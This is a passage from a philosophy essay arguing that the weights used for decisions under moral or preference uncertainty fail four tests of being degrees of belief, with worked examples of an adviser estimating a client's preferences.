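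Elliott argues that all these versions describe the same beliefs, just as lengths stay the same if we measure them on a scale where laying two rods end to end multiplies their numbers instead of adding them. He thinks the rescaling that turns credences into weights does change the beliefs described, even though it also preserves every preference. His test is whether each new credence can be calculated by a rule that depends only on the old credence, and each new utility by a rule that depends only on the old utility. Suppose two hypotheses each have a credence of 0.5, with scales of 1 and 2. Their weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and no such rule can turn 0.5 into both. On this realist view, an agent with equal credences and unequal scales has a different mind from an agent with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 and equal scales, even though the two never choose differently, while a constructivist sees one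 agent described in two ways.

In 2000, Lyle Zynda suggested as a compromise that the only real features of a person's credences are those shared by every set of numbers that produces the same preferences. This is usually taken to leave just their order, so a person can find one thing more likely than another but not much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. If we had to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, we would choose at once, but we would hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. They argue that only the size of the difference in likelihood explains this. Weights make the problem worse because they can reverse even the order, as when credences of 0.6 and 0.4 became weights of 3/7 and 4/7. If Zynda's test includes this rescaling, the agent no longer really finds hypothesis 1 more likely than hypothesis 2.

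So there is good reason to be a realist about credences, but this doesn't settle whether the scales are real. Elliott treats an agent's utilities as real too, because they represent what the agent wants. But an agent that is unsure which preferences to act on may want only to satisfy the correct ones. In that case, the utilities under each hypothesis don't represent desires it already has.

### Four tests

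We can compare credence and weight by asking what we normally expect of a belief. Suppose an adviser has a credence of 0.4 that a client cares more about security than about income. The adviser gives that hypothesis a scale of 2 and the alternative a scale of 1, so its weight is 4/7.

A degree of belief shouldn't depend on how we write down utilities, but the weight, unlike the credence, changes with the normalisation. A real common scale wouldn't prevent this, because even if the size of every gap between outcomes were a fact, we would still have to choose which gap to set to 1 before we could state a weight.

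We should also be able to use a belief to predict evidence. The adviser's credence can be used this way, but predictions based on the weight overstate the probability of answers that favour the high-stakes hypothesis.

We can score a belief for accuracy once we know the truth. Suppose the adviser sees 100 such clients and 40 of them turn out to care more about security. A forecast of 0.4 for every client has an average squared error of 0.24, the lowest of any constant forecast. A forecast of 4/7 has an error of about 0.27. The 4/7 forecast would score best if we doubled the penalty for errors on clients who care more about security, but the score would then depend on the stakes as well as on accuracy.

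Finally, people with different values can share a belief. Another adviser may agree that the chance is 40% but think mistakes are equally bad for both kinds of client, and so have a weight of 0.4. The two advisers can pool their evidence and correct each other's credences without agreeing on how bad the mistakes are. People can also have equal weights without agreeing, as Ruth and Omar did with credences of 0.4 and 0.1.

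The weight fails all four tests, so it isn't a degree of belief. That doesn't refute MacAskill and colleagues, because the weight could be the product of a belief and a real magnitude, and such a product needn't be a belief. For example, an insurer's expected loss on a house depends on two real quantities, the chance of a fire and the cost of rebuilding, but it isn't a probability. Whether the weight includes a real magnitude depends on what the hypotheses are about.

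| Hypotheses about | Evidence the credence predicts | Whether we can score the credence | What the scale might measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | Arguments, and what careful people conclude | Only in principle | Amounts of choice-worthiness, if they exist |
| One's own preferences | One's later choices and feelings | Often, if the choice doesn't change the preferences | How strongly one would feel |
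| Another agent's preferences | What the agent chooses and says | Yes, once we have seen enough choices | Nothing in the agent's choices |

Credences about morality pass the first test, but they are hard to check. No event reveals which theory is true, and MacAskill and colleagues note that a moral theory must have an objective chance of 0 or 1, so there are no frequencies to compare the credences with. People with different values can share these credences, and even someone who doesn't care about morality can find utilitarianism fairly plausible. For this reason, Riedener defines credences by judgments about what is better and not by preferences. The scale could also be real, because a moral theory may include more than a ranking. If absolutism about value is true, two theories with the same ranking can differ in how much they imply is at stake.

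Uncertainty about one's own preferences is easier to check. Someone deciding whether to leave a well-paid job can predict how much they will miss the money, then find out, and a friend who would hate the quieter job can still agree with the prediction. But the new job may change what they want instead of revealing it. The scale for comparing preference strengths may also be meaningful here. MacAskill and colleagues regard it as common sense that we can compare the strength of a person's preferences at different times, though they note that economists have long disputed this. If we can, the person can ask whether they would regret the lost income more than they now resent the lost evenings.

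Learning another agent's preferences is the clearest case in which credences can be tested but the scale cannot. An adviser can forecast whether a client will choose a safe investment or a risky one, and check many such forecasts against the client's choices. But each hypothesis is only that the client's choices fit a certain preference relation, and they fit it equally well at any scale. A complete record of what the client would choose would therefore show which hypothesis is correct without determining the scale. The adviser would also no longer need a scale, since it matters only while at least two hypotheses remain. The scale therefore reflects the adviser's own policy about which mistake to risk, and the views of the weights as instruments or as preferences fit this case best.

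A human client who loses their savings may suffer far more than one who misses a gain. If the adviser's hypotheses include how the client would feel, and feelings have a common unit, the scale could measure something real. But the adviser would then be estimating the client's welfare as well as their preferences, and would need evidence about feelings that a record of choices doesn't contain.
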